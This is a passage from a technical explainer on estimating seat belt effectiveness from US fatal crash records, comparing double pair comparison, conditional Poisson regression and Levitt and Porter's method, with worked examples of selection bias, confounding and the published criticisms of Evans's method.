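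For example, suppose some cars have an air bag for the driver only, which lowers an unbelted driver's risk from 1 to 0.8 times the passenger's. These cars are newer, and their drivers buckle up more. Suppose they account for 20 percent of the control deaths in cars with unbelted drivers and 60 percent in cars with belted drivers. The average ratio of driver to passenger risk, before any effect of belts, is then 0.96 in the first group and 0.88 in the second. If belts halve the risk, the apparent R is 0.5 × 0.88/0.96 = 0.46, which gives an effectiveness of 54 percent instead of 50. The remedy is to do the calculation separately for cars with and without the air bag, and then pool the results.

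The difference in risk between seats has also changed over time. NHTSA found that for unrestrained people, the back seats of cars from the 1960s and 1970s were substantially safer than the front seats, and that this advantage has since shrunk a great deal. *Revisiting Rear Seat Safety* (Rapp van Roden et al., 2026) attributes the trend in the relative risk of injury between back and front seats to better protection in front. Belt use rose over the same decades. Pooling forty years of FARS data with back-seat passengers as controls therefore mixes cars whose back seats differed considerably in how safe they were relative to the front.

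Matching on more features reduces this bias but quickly shrinks the sample. *Female vs. male relative fatality risk in fatal motor vehicle crashes* (2024) applied double pair comparison to sex differences and matched cars on whether the air bags had deployed. One of its estimates, for belted 25-year-old drivers in crashes from 2010 to 2020, used only belted front passengers as controls. The women's risk of death was 4.7 percent higher than the men's, but the 95 percent interval ran from 16 percent lower to 17 percent higher. Across many such conditions, the study estimated that women aged 20 to 40 had about a 20 percent higher risk than men.

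### Putting the pairs into a regression

Conditional Poisson regression makes the same kind of comparison with a statistical model, so the analyst can adjust for several characteristics without splitting the counts by each one. The model assumes that each person's risk of death is a product of separate factors: one for the crash, shared by everyone in the car, one for the seat, one for age, one for sex, and R if the person wore a belt.

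The crash factor is impractical to estimate because every car has its own. The regression avoids it by using only how the deaths in each car were divided among its occupants. Suppose that a driver has 1.2 times a passenger's risk and that R is 0.5. In a car with a belted driver and an unbelted passenger, the driver's risk is then 0.6 times the passenger's. Under the model, each death in such a car has a 0.6/(0.6 + 1), or 37.5 percent, chance of being the driver's. A more severe crash multiplies both risks by the same crash factor, which leaves that share unchanged. The software then searches for the values of R and the other factors that best fit who actually died.

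A car in which both people survived gives no information about R, because there are no deaths to distribute and every value of R fits equally well. If both people wore belts, R multiplies both risks and cancels, so the car provides no direct evidence about R. It still helps to estimate the effects of seat, age and sex, which the regression then uses in the cars where belt use differed.

For Kahane's counts, a regression model with one belt effect for both seats gives an E of 46.3 percent. Allowing separate effects gives about 50 percent for drivers and 41 percent for passengers, the same as double pair comparison. We should expect the two methods to agree here because, with only seats and belts in the model, they use the same four ratios. Regression becomes worthwhile when there are other variables to include. NHTSA used logistic regression alongside double pair comparison for the centre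 back seat, with FARS data from 1990 to 2014. It estimated that lap and shoulder belts there were 58 percent effective in cars (95 percent interval 41 to 69) and 75 percent effective in LTVs (63 to 84).

An analyst using regression still has to know which features cause trouble. In the air bag example above, a model with one driver factor for all cars would go wrong in the same way as the pooled double pair comparison. To avoid this, the analyst has to add an interaction term that lets the driver factor differ between cars with and without the air bag.

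Standard software also gives too wide an interval for the regression's estimate. In the twin data, the matched-pair formula gives a 95 percent interval of 1.51 to 2.19 for the relative risk, while conditional Poisson regression gives 1.39 to 2.38 around the same estimate. As with double pair comparison, this happens because the usual Poisson formula treats the two death counts as independent. Cummings and McKnight report that in simulations the matched-pair interval was correct and the regression's was too wide. They add that bootstrapping (repeating the analysis on many random resamples of the pairs) gives correct intervals, and that in large datasets the difference is often of little practical importance. In Kahane's 1,301 cars with one belted occupant, the two formulas give intervals for E of 41 to 51 percent and 41 to 52 percent.

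Some analysts use Cox regression, a model designed for survival times, and give everyone the same follow-up time. For pairs, this is the same calculation as conditional Poisson regression if the software handles tied times with the Breslow or Efron method. The "exact" options give the odds ratio instead of the risk ratio.

A more serious limitation is that the method requires the people in a car to share one crash factor. *Matched cohort analysis in traffic injury epidemiology*, a 2010 study, simulated cases where they do not, as when researchers match adults to children and a crash is dangerous for the adult without being equally dangerous for the child. When belt use was also correlated with crash severity, conditional Poisson regression gave the right answer only if the two baseline risks were perfectly correlated. Otherwise the relative bias was between 5 and 50 percent, depending on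 how weak the correlation between the risks was and how many people were in the car. Two adults in the front seats come much closer to sharing the same danger than a parent and a toddler do, but a blow to the driver's door still endangers the driver more than the passenger.

### Estimates from later crashes

The best-known result from these methods is an effectiveness of 61 percent, far above the estimates of the 1980s. It comes from *Estimating seat belt effectiveness using matched-pair cohort methods* (Cummings, Wells and Rivara, 2003), which used US fatal crashes from 1986 to 1998 and found an R of 0.39, with a 95 percent interval of 0.37 to 0.41. Studies of earlier crashes had found an R of about 0.55, or an effectiveness of about 45 percent.

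Using data going back to 1975, the researchers rejected the different kind of analysis as an explanation for the new estimate. They also rejected explanations based on newer car models and on changes in the kinds of crashes. Kahane's double pair comparison also gives much higher figures after 1985, so the jump depends on the date of the records rather than the choice of estimator. Errors in recorded belt use can account for it.

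In *Age-based variability in the association between restraint use and injury type* (2022), Benedetti, Humphries and colleagues applied the method to records that cover injuries as well as deaths. They linked police crash reports from Ohio, Utah, Maryland and Kentucky to hospital records for 2009 to 2016 (through 2014 for Kentucky). They took people aged 16 and over in vehicles of model year 2000 or later, and ran conditional Poisson regressions on vehicles with several occupants, at least one of whom had the injury in question. Because they couldn't be sure that a linked crash report and hospital record described the same person, they built five versions of the linked data, in which doubtful links appeared in proportion to their probability, and combined the results.

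In the analysis of deaths, which included 12,746 people, R was 0.26, with an interval of 0.23 to 0.30. Adjusting for the occupants' age, sex, seat and air bag deployment made little difference, since comparing people within vehicles without these adjustments gave 0.27. The estimates by age group ranged from 0.25 to 0.36, with little evidence of a real difference. Belts protected older people less against serious injuries, however, with an R of 0.34 at ages 16 to 30 and 0.64 at 75 and over. Belts reduced torso injuries by 19 percent among people under 50 but showed no clear benefit at 65 and over, which is consistent with the concern that belts can injure a frail chest.

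The estimate of 74 percent effectiveness against death is remarkably high, but it may not be accurate because the belt records come from police reports made under belt laws. The study also lacked data on where each person sat relative to the point of impact, so it could not account for how the seat effect varies with the crash. Benedetti and colleagues calculated how strong an unmeasured factor would need to be to explain away their results and thought one that strong was unlikely. Their calculation supports the conclusion that belts save lives, which was hardly in doubt, but it is less helpful for deciding whether R is 0.26 or 0.45.

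Without the pairing, the same data show the effect of sample selection that Partyka demonstrated. In vehicles with at least one death, 45.1 percent of belted occupants and 58.1 percent of unbelted occupants died, which gives an apparent effectiveness of only 22 percent.

### How a saved life removes its crash from the file

An example with two cars shows how large the error from sample selection can be and why adjusting for severity does not remove it.

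Suppose there are 20,000 equally severe crashes, each between two cars carrying only their drivers. We want to estimate the belt effect for the first driver, who is belted in half of the crashes. The first driver's risk of death is 20 percent unbelted and 10 percent belted, so R is 0.5. The other driver always has a 20 percent risk, independently of what happens to the first. FARS includes a crash if at least one of the two drivers dies.

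| First driver | All crashes | First driver dies | Crashes in FARS | Death rate in FARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbelted | 10,000 | 2,000 | 3,600 | 55.6% |
| Belted | 10,000 | 1,000 | 2,800 | 35.7% |

In 2,000 of the 3,600 crashes with an unbelted first driver, that driver died. In the other 1,600, only the other driver died. For the 2,800 crashes with a belted first driver, the corresponding counts are 1,000 and 1,800. A regression of death on belt use in this file would compare 35.7 percent with 55.6 percent, giving an R of 0.64 and an effectiveness of 36 percent instead of 50.

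Belts saved 1,000 first drivers here. In 200 of those crashes the other driver died anyway, so the file includes the saved driver as a belted survivor. In the other 800 nobody died, so those crashes are missing from the file. The file therefore includes every belted first driver who died but only a fifth of those whom belts saved. The 800 missing crashes are the difference between 3,600 and 2,800.

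The same reasoning gives a general formula. Let p be the unbelted first driver's risk and q the other driver's. A crash enters the file with probability q + p(1 − q) if the first driver is unbelted and q + Rp(1 − q) if belted. Dividing each driver's risk of death by the matching probability gives the death rates in the file, and their ratio is

apparent R = R × [q + p(1 − q)] / [q + Rp(1 − q)].

When belts work, R is below 1, so the fraction is greater than 1 and the apparent R is too high. If q is 0, as when a lone driver hits a tree, the apparent R is 1 and belts seem to have no effect. If the other driver is much more likely to die than the first driver, the fraction is close to 1 and the bias nearly disappears.

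Every crash in this example was equally severe, so adjusting for severity could not have helped. In real data severity varies, which adds a second error in the same direction. It generally takes a harder crash to kill a belted person, so belted people who are in the file because they died tend to have been in worse crashes than the unbelted people who died.

### Keeping only crashes in which someone in the other car died

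Levitt and Porter solve the problem by discarding more data. They include a person in one car only if somebody in the other car died. That death puts the crash in the file whether or not the person studied survived, so that person's belt use doesn't affect whether the crash is included.

In the example, the other driver dies in 2,000 crashes where the first driver is unbelted and in 2,000 where the first driver is belted. The first driver also dies in 400 of the unbelted cases and 200 of the belted ones. The first driver's death rates are therefore 20 and 10 percent, which gives the correct R of 0.5.

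The selection disappears in the same way in the real records. In all fatal crashes in the data, an occupant's probability of death was 100 percent when the vehicles held one person in total, 54 percent when they held two, and 27 percent when they held five. The probability falls because a crash enters the file if anyone dies, and more occupants give it more ways to enter, not because the crash is four times safer. Among people in crashes where someone in a different vehicle died, the probability stayed at about 7 percent regardless of the number of occupants.

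Levitt and Porter require a death in the other car. They consider also accepting a death elsewhere in the same car, which would put the crash in the file too, but reject this because the fates of people in the same car remain linked even after controlling for severity and everything recorded. Double pair comparison still works despite this link because it counts deaths and never uses a survival rate.

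### What the method assumes

Levitt and Porter state three assumptions. The first, A1, is that once we know both drivers' recorded characteristics, their belt use and the severity of the crash, knowing whether one driver died doesn't help predict whether the other did. Any other factors that affect each driver's survival, such as a weak heart in one driver and a faulty steering column in the other car, must be unrelated. This assumption is fairly mild. It allows, for example, drunk drivers to hit sober ones more often than chance would predict.

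A2 is harder to accept. It is the assumption that, among people with the same recorded characteristics whose crash killed someone in the other car, the belted and unbelted had equally severe crashes. This has to be assumed because the two people being compared are now in different crashes, so severity does not cancel. If careful people both buckle up and have gentler crashes, the estimate is too high. If belts make people feel safe enough to drive recklessly, an effect associated with the economist Sam Peltzman, it may be too low. Levitt and Porter try to make the assumption plausible by including as much as they can in the regression: age, sex, driving record, the weights of both vehicles, the time of day, the speed limit, and whether the road was rural.

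The third assumption, A3, is that among people with the same recorded characteristics in equally severe crashes, belt use is unrelated to anything else about them that affects their survival. Otherwise the comparison may correctly describe the death rates of belted and unbelted people without showing what the belts did. If people in poor health were less likely to buckle up, some of the extra deaths among unbelted people would be due to poor health.

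### What Levitt and Porter found

The sample came from FARS data for 1994 to 1997 and covered front-seat occupants in two-vehicle crashes, excluding large trucks, children in car seats and older vehicles. It included about 40,000 people, 39 percent of whom died. Requiring a death in the other vehicle reduced the sample to about 20,000 people, 9 percent of whom died.

The table gives the estimated effectiveness of belts in percent. In direct frontal crashes the main impact was straight ahead, and partial frontal crashes had some frontal component.

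| Vehicle and comparison | Direct frontal | Partial frontal | Non-frontal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, all fatal crashes, raw | 35 | 28 | 20 |
| Cars, death in other vehicle, raw | 49 | 60 | 66 |
| Cars, death in other vehicle, adjusted | 50 | 59 | 70 |
| LTVs, all fatal crashes, raw | 65 | 58 | 54 |
| LTVs, death in other vehicle, raw | 69 | 75 | 78 |
| LTVs, death in other vehicle, adjusted | 64 | 71 | 76 |

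For cars, the correction roughly doubles the estimate, from 20–35 percent to 49–66 percent in the raw data. It matters less for LTVs, probably because, based on the formula above, people in pickups and SUVs are less likely to die than car occupants. Their crashes therefore enter the file more often because someone in the other vehicle died, and their own belt use has less effect on which crashes are recorded.

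The adjusted estimates range from 50 to 76 percent, and Levitt and Porter summarise them as roughly 60. They conclude that belts are more effective than researchers had generally believed. Adjustment changed the estimates little, which might mean that belted and unbelted people had similar crashes, or equally that the recorded characteristics measure severity poorly.

In a more informative sensitivity check, they repeated the regression with a separate effect for each vehicle, which limits the comparison to people in the same vehicle and so no longer relies on A2. For direct frontal crashes, the estimates fell from 50 to 38 percent in cars and from 64 to 53 percent in LTVs. For partial frontal crashes, they fell from 59 to 35 percent in cars and from 71 to 57 percent in LTVs. More than 70 percent of the vehicles had only one front-seat occupant and could not contribute, so the standard errors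 were large, between 10 and 18 points. No single fall is clearly more than chance, but all four are in the same direction, and their precision-weighted average is about 15 points, with a standard error of about 6. A likely explanation is that belted people had milder crashes than unbelted people in other vehicles, in ways that the original regression missed. The new estimates for cars are slightly below NHTSA's 45 percent, while the original ones were above it.

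Missing belt records had less influence. Levitt and Porter recoded everyone whose belt use was unknown as belted, and then as unbelted. The largest change was 9 points, for partial frontal crashes in cars, and most were 4 points or less. This check does not address belt use that the police recorded wrongly. The data are from 1994 to 1997, so false claims of belt use are a problem here too, as in the other estimates from after 1985.

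The restriction also changes which crashes the estimate describes. A vehicle is more likely to kill someone in the other vehicle if it is heavy or strikes with its front. Direct frontal impacts rose from 54 percent of the full sample to 73 percent of the restricted one, and cars fell from 59 to 43 percent. That left only 869 people, out of 7,585, for estimating the effect in non-frontal crashes of cars. The restricted sample also excludes single-vehicle crashes, in which Evans and Frick found belts more effective than in two-car crashes. Levitt and Porter warn that the result may not readily apply outside their sample.

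### A different "double pair comparison"

Levitt and Porter criticise a method they call "double pair comparison", but it is different from the one Evans invented. Researchers used the method they criticise to study air bags, which protect people mainly in frontal crashes. They compared the ratio of frontal to non-frontal deaths between drivers with air bags and drivers without them. A lower ratio with air bags would mean that the air bags had saved lives.

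This method requires drivers with and without air bags to have the same proportion of frontal crashes, and Levitt and Porter show that they probably didn't. Drivers with air bags were less likely to have been drinking, and more likely to be women and over 25. Careful drivers are hit by others more often than they hit others, so fewer of their crashes are frontal. The ratio of frontal to non-frontal crashes was 72 percent lower for sober drivers than for drinking drivers, and 28 percent lower for women than for men. On Levitt and Porter's data, the method gave an effectiveness of 42 percent for air bags in direct frontal crashes, while their regressions gave 16 to 17 percent.

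That method uses different people in different crashes as controls. Evans's control sits beside the subject in the same crash, so a difference in how often people have frontal crashes does not by itself bias his estimate. It could do so only if the relative risk of the two seats changed with the direction of impact.

### Choosing an estimator

Double pair comparison is usually enough for a first estimate from cars with two front-seat occupants, and a reader can check it with a calculator. Conditional Poisson regression is better when several characteristics matter at once or when cars hold three or more people. Levitt and Porter's method makes a stronger assumption about crash severity, but it is useful for studying lone drivers, whom the other three methods leave out. It is also useful alongside a comparison within cars, because a gap between the two results, like the one in their own data,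 suggests that the severity assumption may be wrong. All four methods need accurate belt records.

| Method | Data needed | Main assumptions | Whom the estimate covers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mantel-Haenszel stratification | Deaths in cars with one belted and one unbelted occupant | Both people would face equal risk without belts, or any differences balance out | People riding with someone who made the opposite choice about belts | Ignores seat position, age and sex unless the analyst restricts the pairs |
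| Double pair comparison | Deaths of subject and control, in cars with belted and with unbelted subjects | The subject-to-control risk ratio, apart from the belt, is on average the same in both groups of cars | Belted subjects in cars with a control occupant | Each further characteristic splits the counts |
| Conditional Poisson regression | One record per person, for cars with at least two occupants and one death | Everyone in the car shares one crash factor, and the model includes the interactions that matter | People in cars with several occupants | A missing interaction biases the result without any visible sign, and standard intervals are too wide |
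| Levitt and Porter's restriction | Records of deaths and survivors in two-vehicle crashes, with details of people, vehicles and roads | Belted and unbelted people with the same recorded characteristics have equally severe crashes | Front-seat occupants, including lone drivers, whose crash killed someone in the other vehicle | Severity does not cancel, and single-vehicle crashes are missing |

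## How differences between belt users and non-users can still bias the estimate

Belt users have milder crashes than non-users, and double pair comparison stops this difference from distorting the comparison between them. But belts work better in milder crashes, so an estimate that is right for belt users can be too high for non-users. The estimate can be wrong for belt users too, if differences between drivers and their passengers are correlated with who buckles up.

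### One belt, three answers

Suppose there are only two kinds of crash. In a moderate crash, an unbelted driver has a 10 percent risk of death, and a belt halves it. In a severe crash, the risk is 80 percent, and a belt cuts it by a fifth, to 64 percent. Belted drivers have 1,000 moderate crashes and 20 severe ones, while unbelted drivers have 1,000 and 100. Every car also carries an unbelted passenger, who has the same risk of death as an unbelted driver in the same crash.

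| Drivers | Crashes | Driver deaths without belts | Driver deaths with belts | Passenger deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belted | 1,020 | 100 + 16 = 116 | 50 + 12.8 = 62.8 | 116 |
| Unbelted | 1,100 | 100 + 80 = 180 | 50 + 64 = 114 | 180 |

The 62.8 and 180 driver deaths actually occur. The 116 and 114 are the deaths that would have occurred if the same drivers had made the opposite choice about wearing a belt, so no crash file contains them.

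The naive comparison divides the death rate among belted drivers (62.8/1,020, or 6.2 percent) by the rate among unbelted drivers (180/1,100, or 16.4 percent). This gives an R of 0.38 and an E of 62 percent.

Double pair comparison divides 62.8/116 by 180/180, which gives an R of 0.54 and an E of 46 percent. That is exactly right for the belted drivers, because belts saved 53.2 of the 116 who would have died without them.

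If the unbelted drivers had worn belts in their own crashes, their deaths would have fallen from 180 to 114, a reduction of 37 percent. The belts are the same, but a larger share of the unbelted drivers' deaths occur in severe crashes, where belts are less effective.

Pairing removes the confounding that accounts for the drop from 62 to 46 percent. The remaining gap, between 46 and 37 percent, is not confounding, because each figure is correct for its own set of crashes. But applying the 46 percent figure to the wrong people produces an error. If someone applied it to the 180 unbelted drivers, they would predict that belts would save 83 lives, when the true number is 66.

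Belts would save 6.0 of every 100 unbelted drivers who crash, compared with the 5.2 they save of every 100 belted drivers. Unbelted drivers have more to gain, even though belts would cut their risk of death by a smaller percentage, because that risk is much higher to begin with.

If crash severity were recorded, an analyst could get the 37 percent from the same deaths. Double pair comparison gives an R of 0.5 within the moderate crashes and 0.8 within the severe ones. Applying these to the unbelted drivers' 100 moderate and 80 severe deaths gives 114 expected deaths if they had all worn belts, which is 37 percent fewer than 180. FARS has no good measure of severity, but it records related factors, such as the direction of impact and whether the car rolled over.

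Splitting the data by crash type can change the estimate a great deal. Morgan (1999), in the NHTSA study *Effectiveness of Lap/Shoulder Belts in the Back Outboard Seating Positions*, used double pair comparison on FARS data from 1988 to mid-1997. Lap belts in the back window seats of cars were 32 percent effective overall, but 1 percent effective in frontal crashes, 48 percent in all others and 76 percent in rollovers. The overall figure implies that about a third of the deaths expected without belts were in frontal crashes. If half had been, the overall estimate for the same belts would have been about 25 percent.

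Partyka's adjusted figures for lap and shoulder belts, 52 percent in belted people's crashes and 38 percent in unbelted people's, are real counterparts to the 46 and the 37. Partyka also estimated how effective belts would be if everyone wore them, and got 39 percent. That is close to the figure for unbelted people because they made up 91 percent of her weighted data. The figures for serious injuries followed the same pattern, at 44, 38 and 37 percent. The figures for lap belts worn alone did not, at 21, 22 and 22 percent against death, but her weighted data included only 22 deaths among people wearing just a lap belt, too few to say much about such a difference.

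### Who takes up belts

Selective recruitment is the tendency of people who take up belts to differ in crash risk from those who still go without. Evans (1996), in *Safety-Belt Effectiveness*, looked for it in the National Accident Sampling System, a sample of crashes that includes an estimate of each car's change in speed, and in published police data with a rougher measure of severity. In both sources, the share of drivers wearing belts fell as crashes became more severe, and so did the belts' effectiveness. Accounting for severity lowered the estimated effectiveness against injuries in the sampled crashes from 60 percent to 40 percent.

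This is good evidence that the conditions in the two-severity example exist in real crashes. Evans also concludes that the results fit his earlier double pair estimate of 42 percent, plus or minus 4, for driver deaths. He describes the double pair method as unaffected by these biases. That is right about the step from 62 to 46 in the example, but not the step from 46 to 37, because a double pair estimate from belted drivers' crashes measures effectiveness in those crashes.

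The agreement is also fairly loose. The 40 percent is for injuries, and Evans finds belts more effective against deaths, so the two numbers don't have to match. The adjustment depends on the estimated change in speed, which Partyka found was often missing for the crashes in which belts seemed to help most. And with a standard error of 4 points, we can't tell from an estimate of 42 percent whether the right figure for a particular group is 46 or 37.

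Selective recruitment also changes a correct estimate over time. Suppose the more careful half of the unbelted drivers in the example, with 500 moderate crashes and 30 severe ones, start wearing belts. The belted group now has 1,500 moderate and 50 severe crashes, and its E falls from 46 to 44 percent. The drivers who still don't wear belts have 500 moderate and 70 severe crashes, and their E falls from 37 to 34 percent. Both figures fall even though the belts haven't changed, because the new wearers' crashes were more severe on average than those of the existing wearers but less severe than those of the drivers who remain unbelted.

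So if belt laws get people who have more severe crashes to start wearing belts, we should expect double pair estimates to fall. In FARS they rose instead, to more than 60 percent after 1985. False claims of belt use can explain that rise, but selective recruitment can't. Who obeys a belt law does still affect how many lives it saves.

### When one seat's risk changes more than the other's

In the example so far, an unbelted driver always had the same risk as the passenger. The method allows the two risks to differ, as long as their ratio k has the same average in both groups of cars. If k varies with crash severity, its average will differ between belted and unbelted drivers, because their crashes differ in severity.

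Suppose the driver's seat is the more dangerous one in moderate crashes, perhaps because of the steering column, so that an unbelted driver has a 15 percent risk there and the passenger still has 10. In severe crashes both have 80 percent, since a crash that violent is likely to kill anyone. The deaths are now:

| Drivers | Driver deaths | Passenger deaths | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belted | 75 + 12.8 = 87.8 | 116 | 0.757 |
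| Unbelted | 150 + 80 = 230 | 180 | 1.278 |

Dividing 0.757 by 1.278 gives 0.59, so the estimated effectiveness, E, is 41 percent. In the belted drivers' crashes, 166 drivers would have died without belts and 87.8 died with them, so the true effectiveness is 47 percent. The estimate is too low because belted drivers have mostly moderate crashes, in which the driver's seat is more dangerous than the passenger's regardless of belt use. If the passenger's seat is instead the more dangerous one in moderate crashes, with a 15 percent risk of death for the passenger and 10 percent for an unbelted driver, the estimate is 52 percent and the true effectiveness is 46 percent.

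Calculating k separately for milder and more severe kinds of crash, using cars in which neither person wore a belt, would test for this bias. Kahane's data include plenty of these cars, almost 28,000. His overall k of 0.98, and Evans's finding that the two front seats are about equally dangerous for people of the same age and sex, make a large bias of this sort less likely. They don't rule it out, because large differences between kinds of crash can still average out to 1.

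Side impacts are the obvious case, because they mainly endanger whichever of the driver and passenger is sitting on the side that is hit. Partyka found that sitting on the side of the impact rather than the opposite side made a large difference in cars, but not in pickup trucks.

Suppose k is 3 for impacts on the driver's side, 1/3 for impacts on the passenger's side and 1 for all others. If 10 percent of the unbelted drivers' passengers who die are in driver's-side impacts and 30 percent are in passenger's-side impacts, k averages 1. If the shares for belted drivers' passengers are 12 and 28 percent, k averages 1.05 for them, and a true E of 50 is estimated as 47. If belted drivers instead have relatively more passenger's-side impacts, the estimate is too high. As with the air bags, the remedy is to make the comparison separately for each direction of impact.

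### Age, sex and frailty

The method requires the difference between driver and passenger to be the same in cars with belted drivers as in cars with unbelted drivers. The people in the two groups of cars can otherwise differ. For example, if belted drivers and their passengers are both ten years older than the people in the other cars, their extra frailty raises both death counts by about the same proportion and cancels out.

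Age affects the risk of death enough that even small age differences between the groups can bias the estimate. In his 2001 study of age, Evans estimates that a man's risk of death from the same impact rises by 2.52 percent for each year after 20, and a woman's by 2.16 percent. A man of 70 is therefore about 3.5 times as likely to die as a man of 20. Suppose the drivers in both groups are equally old, but the passengers of belted drivers are five years older than the passengers of unbelted ones. The older passengers' risk of death is about 13 percent higher, so more of them die. This makes the belted drivers' crashes look more severe than they were, and raises the estimate of E from a true 50 percent to 56 percent. If the passengers of belted drivers are younger instead, as when belted parents drive their unbelted teenagers, belts look less effective than they are.

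Differences in passengers' sex can bias the estimate in the same way, though the effect is smaller. If 70 percent of belted drivers' passengers were women but only 50 percent of unbelted drivers' passengers were, and women's risk were 28 percent higher, as Evans estimated, a true effectiveness of 50 percent would be estimated as 52 percent.

Evans splits the controls by age, sex and belt use, which accounts for differences between the passengers. Drivers also need to be split by age if belted and unbelted drivers differ in age within each group. Evans warns against directly comparing drivers of very different ages. A 20-year-old driver and a 70-year-old driver who both carry a 20-year-old passenger may have quite different kinds of crashes, so he compared drivers five years apart in age and multiplied the results together.

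Splitting only works for characteristics that the file records. FARS records age and sex, but not whether someone has a weak heart. If a fifth of unbelted drivers, and no belted ones, had a condition that made them 1.5 times as likely to die from the same impact, a true E of 50 would be estimated as 55. We can't check for this directly in FARS, although the condition would have to be more common in unbelted drivers than in the passengers next to them to cause the bias.

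### Cars in which only one person wears a belt

Only about 4 percent of the cars in Kahane's data were mixed, with one belted and one unbelted person in the front. Evans could mostly leave such cars out of his study of age, but a study of belts can't, because the comparison between belted and unbelted drivers depends on them. All of the belted drivers come from mixed cars when unbelted passengers are the control, and all of the unbelted drivers do when belted passengers are the control.

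We should ask why one person buckled up and the other didn't. The unbelted passenger might have been asleep with the seat reclined, drunk, or too ill to be comfortable in a belt. Any of these could make that passenger more likely to die than an unbelted passenger in a car where nobody wears a belt.

Suppose the unbelted person in a mixed car has 1.2 times the usual risk of death relative to the other person, and the true R is 0.5. With unbelted passengers as the control, the extra deaths are among the belted drivers' passengers, and the estimated R is 0.5/1.2, or 0.42. With belted passengers as the control, the extra deaths are among the unbelted drivers, and the estimated R is again 0.42. Both calculations therefore give the same E, 58 percent instead of the true 50 percent.

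This makes the agreement between Kahane's two estimates, 50.3 and 50.1 percent, less reassuring. The estimates would differ if the unbelted passengers in mixed cars were unusually frail and the unbelted drivers weren't, but not if both groups were unusual to the same degree. The agreement is therefore evidence only against a bias that affects one group more than the other.

A comparison across vehicles is more informative, because it doesn't depend on mixed cars. Levitt and Porter's estimates for frontal crashes fell by about 15 points when they restricted their regressions to people in the same vehicle, a comparison that does depend on mixed cars. If unusual people in mixed cars were raising the within-vehicle estimates a lot, we would expect the estimates to have risen instead. This is only weak reassurance, because belted people's milder crashes probably raised the estimates across vehicles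 and could have hidden a smaller bias.

### When one person's belt protects the other

If a belt keeps the driver from being thrown against the passenger, it also lowers the passenger's risk. Passenger deaths then no longer measure crash severity in the same way in cars with belted drivers as in cars with unbelted drivers.

Suppose the driver's belt cuts the passenger's risk by 10 percent and the driver's own risk by half. For every 100 passengers who would die next to unbelted drivers, 90 would die next to belted drivers in the same crashes. The driver-to-passenger ratio therefore falls from 1 to 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, instead of to 0.5, and E is estimated at 44 percent when it is really 50. In general, the apparent R is R/(1 − s), where s is the share of the control's risk that the subject's belt removes. The estimate of E is too low because the driver's belt also saves passengers, and fewer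 passenger deaths raise the ratio.

The passenger's belt may also affect the driver's risk, but this is less of a problem. The passenger's belt use is the same in both groups, so the effect cancels as long as it changes the risk by the same proportion for belted and unbelted drivers.

Cummings and Rivara (2004), in *Car Occupant Death According to the Restraint Use of Other Occupants*, tried to measure how much danger an unbelted occupant adds. They used FARS data from 1988 to 2000 to compare two "target" occupants of the same car, such as two people in the front, one with an unbelted person behind and the other with a belted person behind. Both targets were in the same crash, so its severity was the same for both. At least one target in each pair died, and the data included 61,834 pairs in the front seats, 5,278 in the back and 21,127 on the left or right side.

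The University of Washington's *Unbelted drivers and passengers can cause fatal injuries to others who ride* (2004) reports that a belted person in front of an unbelted one was 20 percent more likely to die than one in front of a belted person. For people in the back, the risk was about 22 percent higher when the person in front was unbelted. In *Tips from Other Journals*, a summary for family doctors, Wellbery reports that if the association is causal, belts in the back would prevent about one in six deaths of belted people in the front. She adds that the researchers thought confounding might explain one of their findings. The belt records also come from years when false claims of belt use were a problem.

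These figures are for pairs in which one person sits behind the other. A driver and a front passenger sit side by side, where an unbelted occupant probably does most harm to the other in side impacts and rollovers, so 10 percent may be too high an allowance for them. But Evans also used people in the back as controls for people in the front. If a driver's belt removes the 22 percent of extra risk for a control in the back, the estimate will be 39 when the true E is 50. Comparing estimates based on front and back controls would therefore be a useful check, preferably for frontal crashes, which throw unbelted people in the back towards the front. If unbelted occupants are a large problem, the estimates should differ in a predictable way.

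### The dispute over the method

Griffin (1989) criticised Evans's method in a Texas Transportation Institute report, *A criticism of Evans' double pair comparison method*. Evans had already published his own *Examination of some possible biases in double pair comparison estimates of safety belt effectiveness*, which his *List of Publications* (2025) dates to 1988.

Evans made a reasonable case in his 1991 book for applying the results to lone drivers. His argument doesn't resolve objections about mixed cars or about frailty that the file doesn't record, because both problems would distort the estimate even for drivers with passengers.

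*Indirect Methods to Account for Exposure in Highway Safety Studies* (1996) is a later text from Griffin's institute, written by O. J. Pendleton for the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) as a guide for road safety researchers. Pendleton calls double pair comparison a "very clever application" of a procedure that Woolf published in 1955 for combining odds ratios, but makes a more technical objection, which Griffin may also have made, that Evans uses the same deaths more than once without allowing for it.

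Pendleton's example is Evans's 1988 study of passengers in the right back seat. In cars where neither the driver nor this passenger wore a belt, 6,264 drivers and 4,876 passengers died. In the 70 cars where only the passenger was belted, 48 drivers and 31 passengers died. R is 31/48 divided by 4,876/6,264, or 0.83. Evans repeated the calculation with belted drivers as the control, then with the front passenger and the other back passenger, and averaged the six results. In a full car, one back passenger's death appears in three of the comparisons. Averaging the results as if they were independent makes the final figure look more precise than it is.

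The objection is correct, but it concerns the margin of error and doesn't suggest that belts work better or worse than Evans estimated. At worst, if three comparisons held no more information than one, the standard error would be too small by a factor of the square root of 3. Evans's estimate of 18 percent for lap belts in the back, with a standard error of 9, would then have a standard error of about 16, and we couldn't rule out that those belts did nothing. The true standard error is between the two, since each comparison adds the deaths of a different set of control occupants.

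The abstract of *The Effectiveness of Safety Belts in Preventing Fatalities* describes its 46 estimates as essentially independent, and the same objection applies. Evans did allow for shared data when he combined his driver and passenger results in that paper. An analyst today can handle the whole problem by resampling entire cars and repeating all the comparisons on each resample.

### Correcting a back-seat estimate

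Evans later criticized Morgan's double pair estimates, which had found lap and shoulder belts in the back of cars to be 44 percent effective, with bounds of 38 and 50. That figure was an average over five types of control. The estimate was only 36 percent when the control was belted people in the front, which gave by far the largest samples. If all of the assumptions had held, the choice of control shouldn't have mattered much.

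In an unfinished paper from 1999, Evans tried to work out how much of the 36 percent was real. He used Morgan's counts for belted controls:

| Back-seat passenger | Only back passenger died | Only front occupant died | Both died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lap belt | 860 | 804 | 275 |
| Lap and shoulder belt | 601 | 674 | 206 |
| Unbelted | 2,312 | 1,382 | 716 |

For lap belts, R is (1,135/1,079)/(3,028/2,098), or 0.73, so E is 27 percent. Data from 1975 to 1986 had given an estimate of 18 percent for the same kind of belt. Evans assumed that 18 percent was correct and that the extra 9 points came from unbelted survivors whom the police had recorded as belted.

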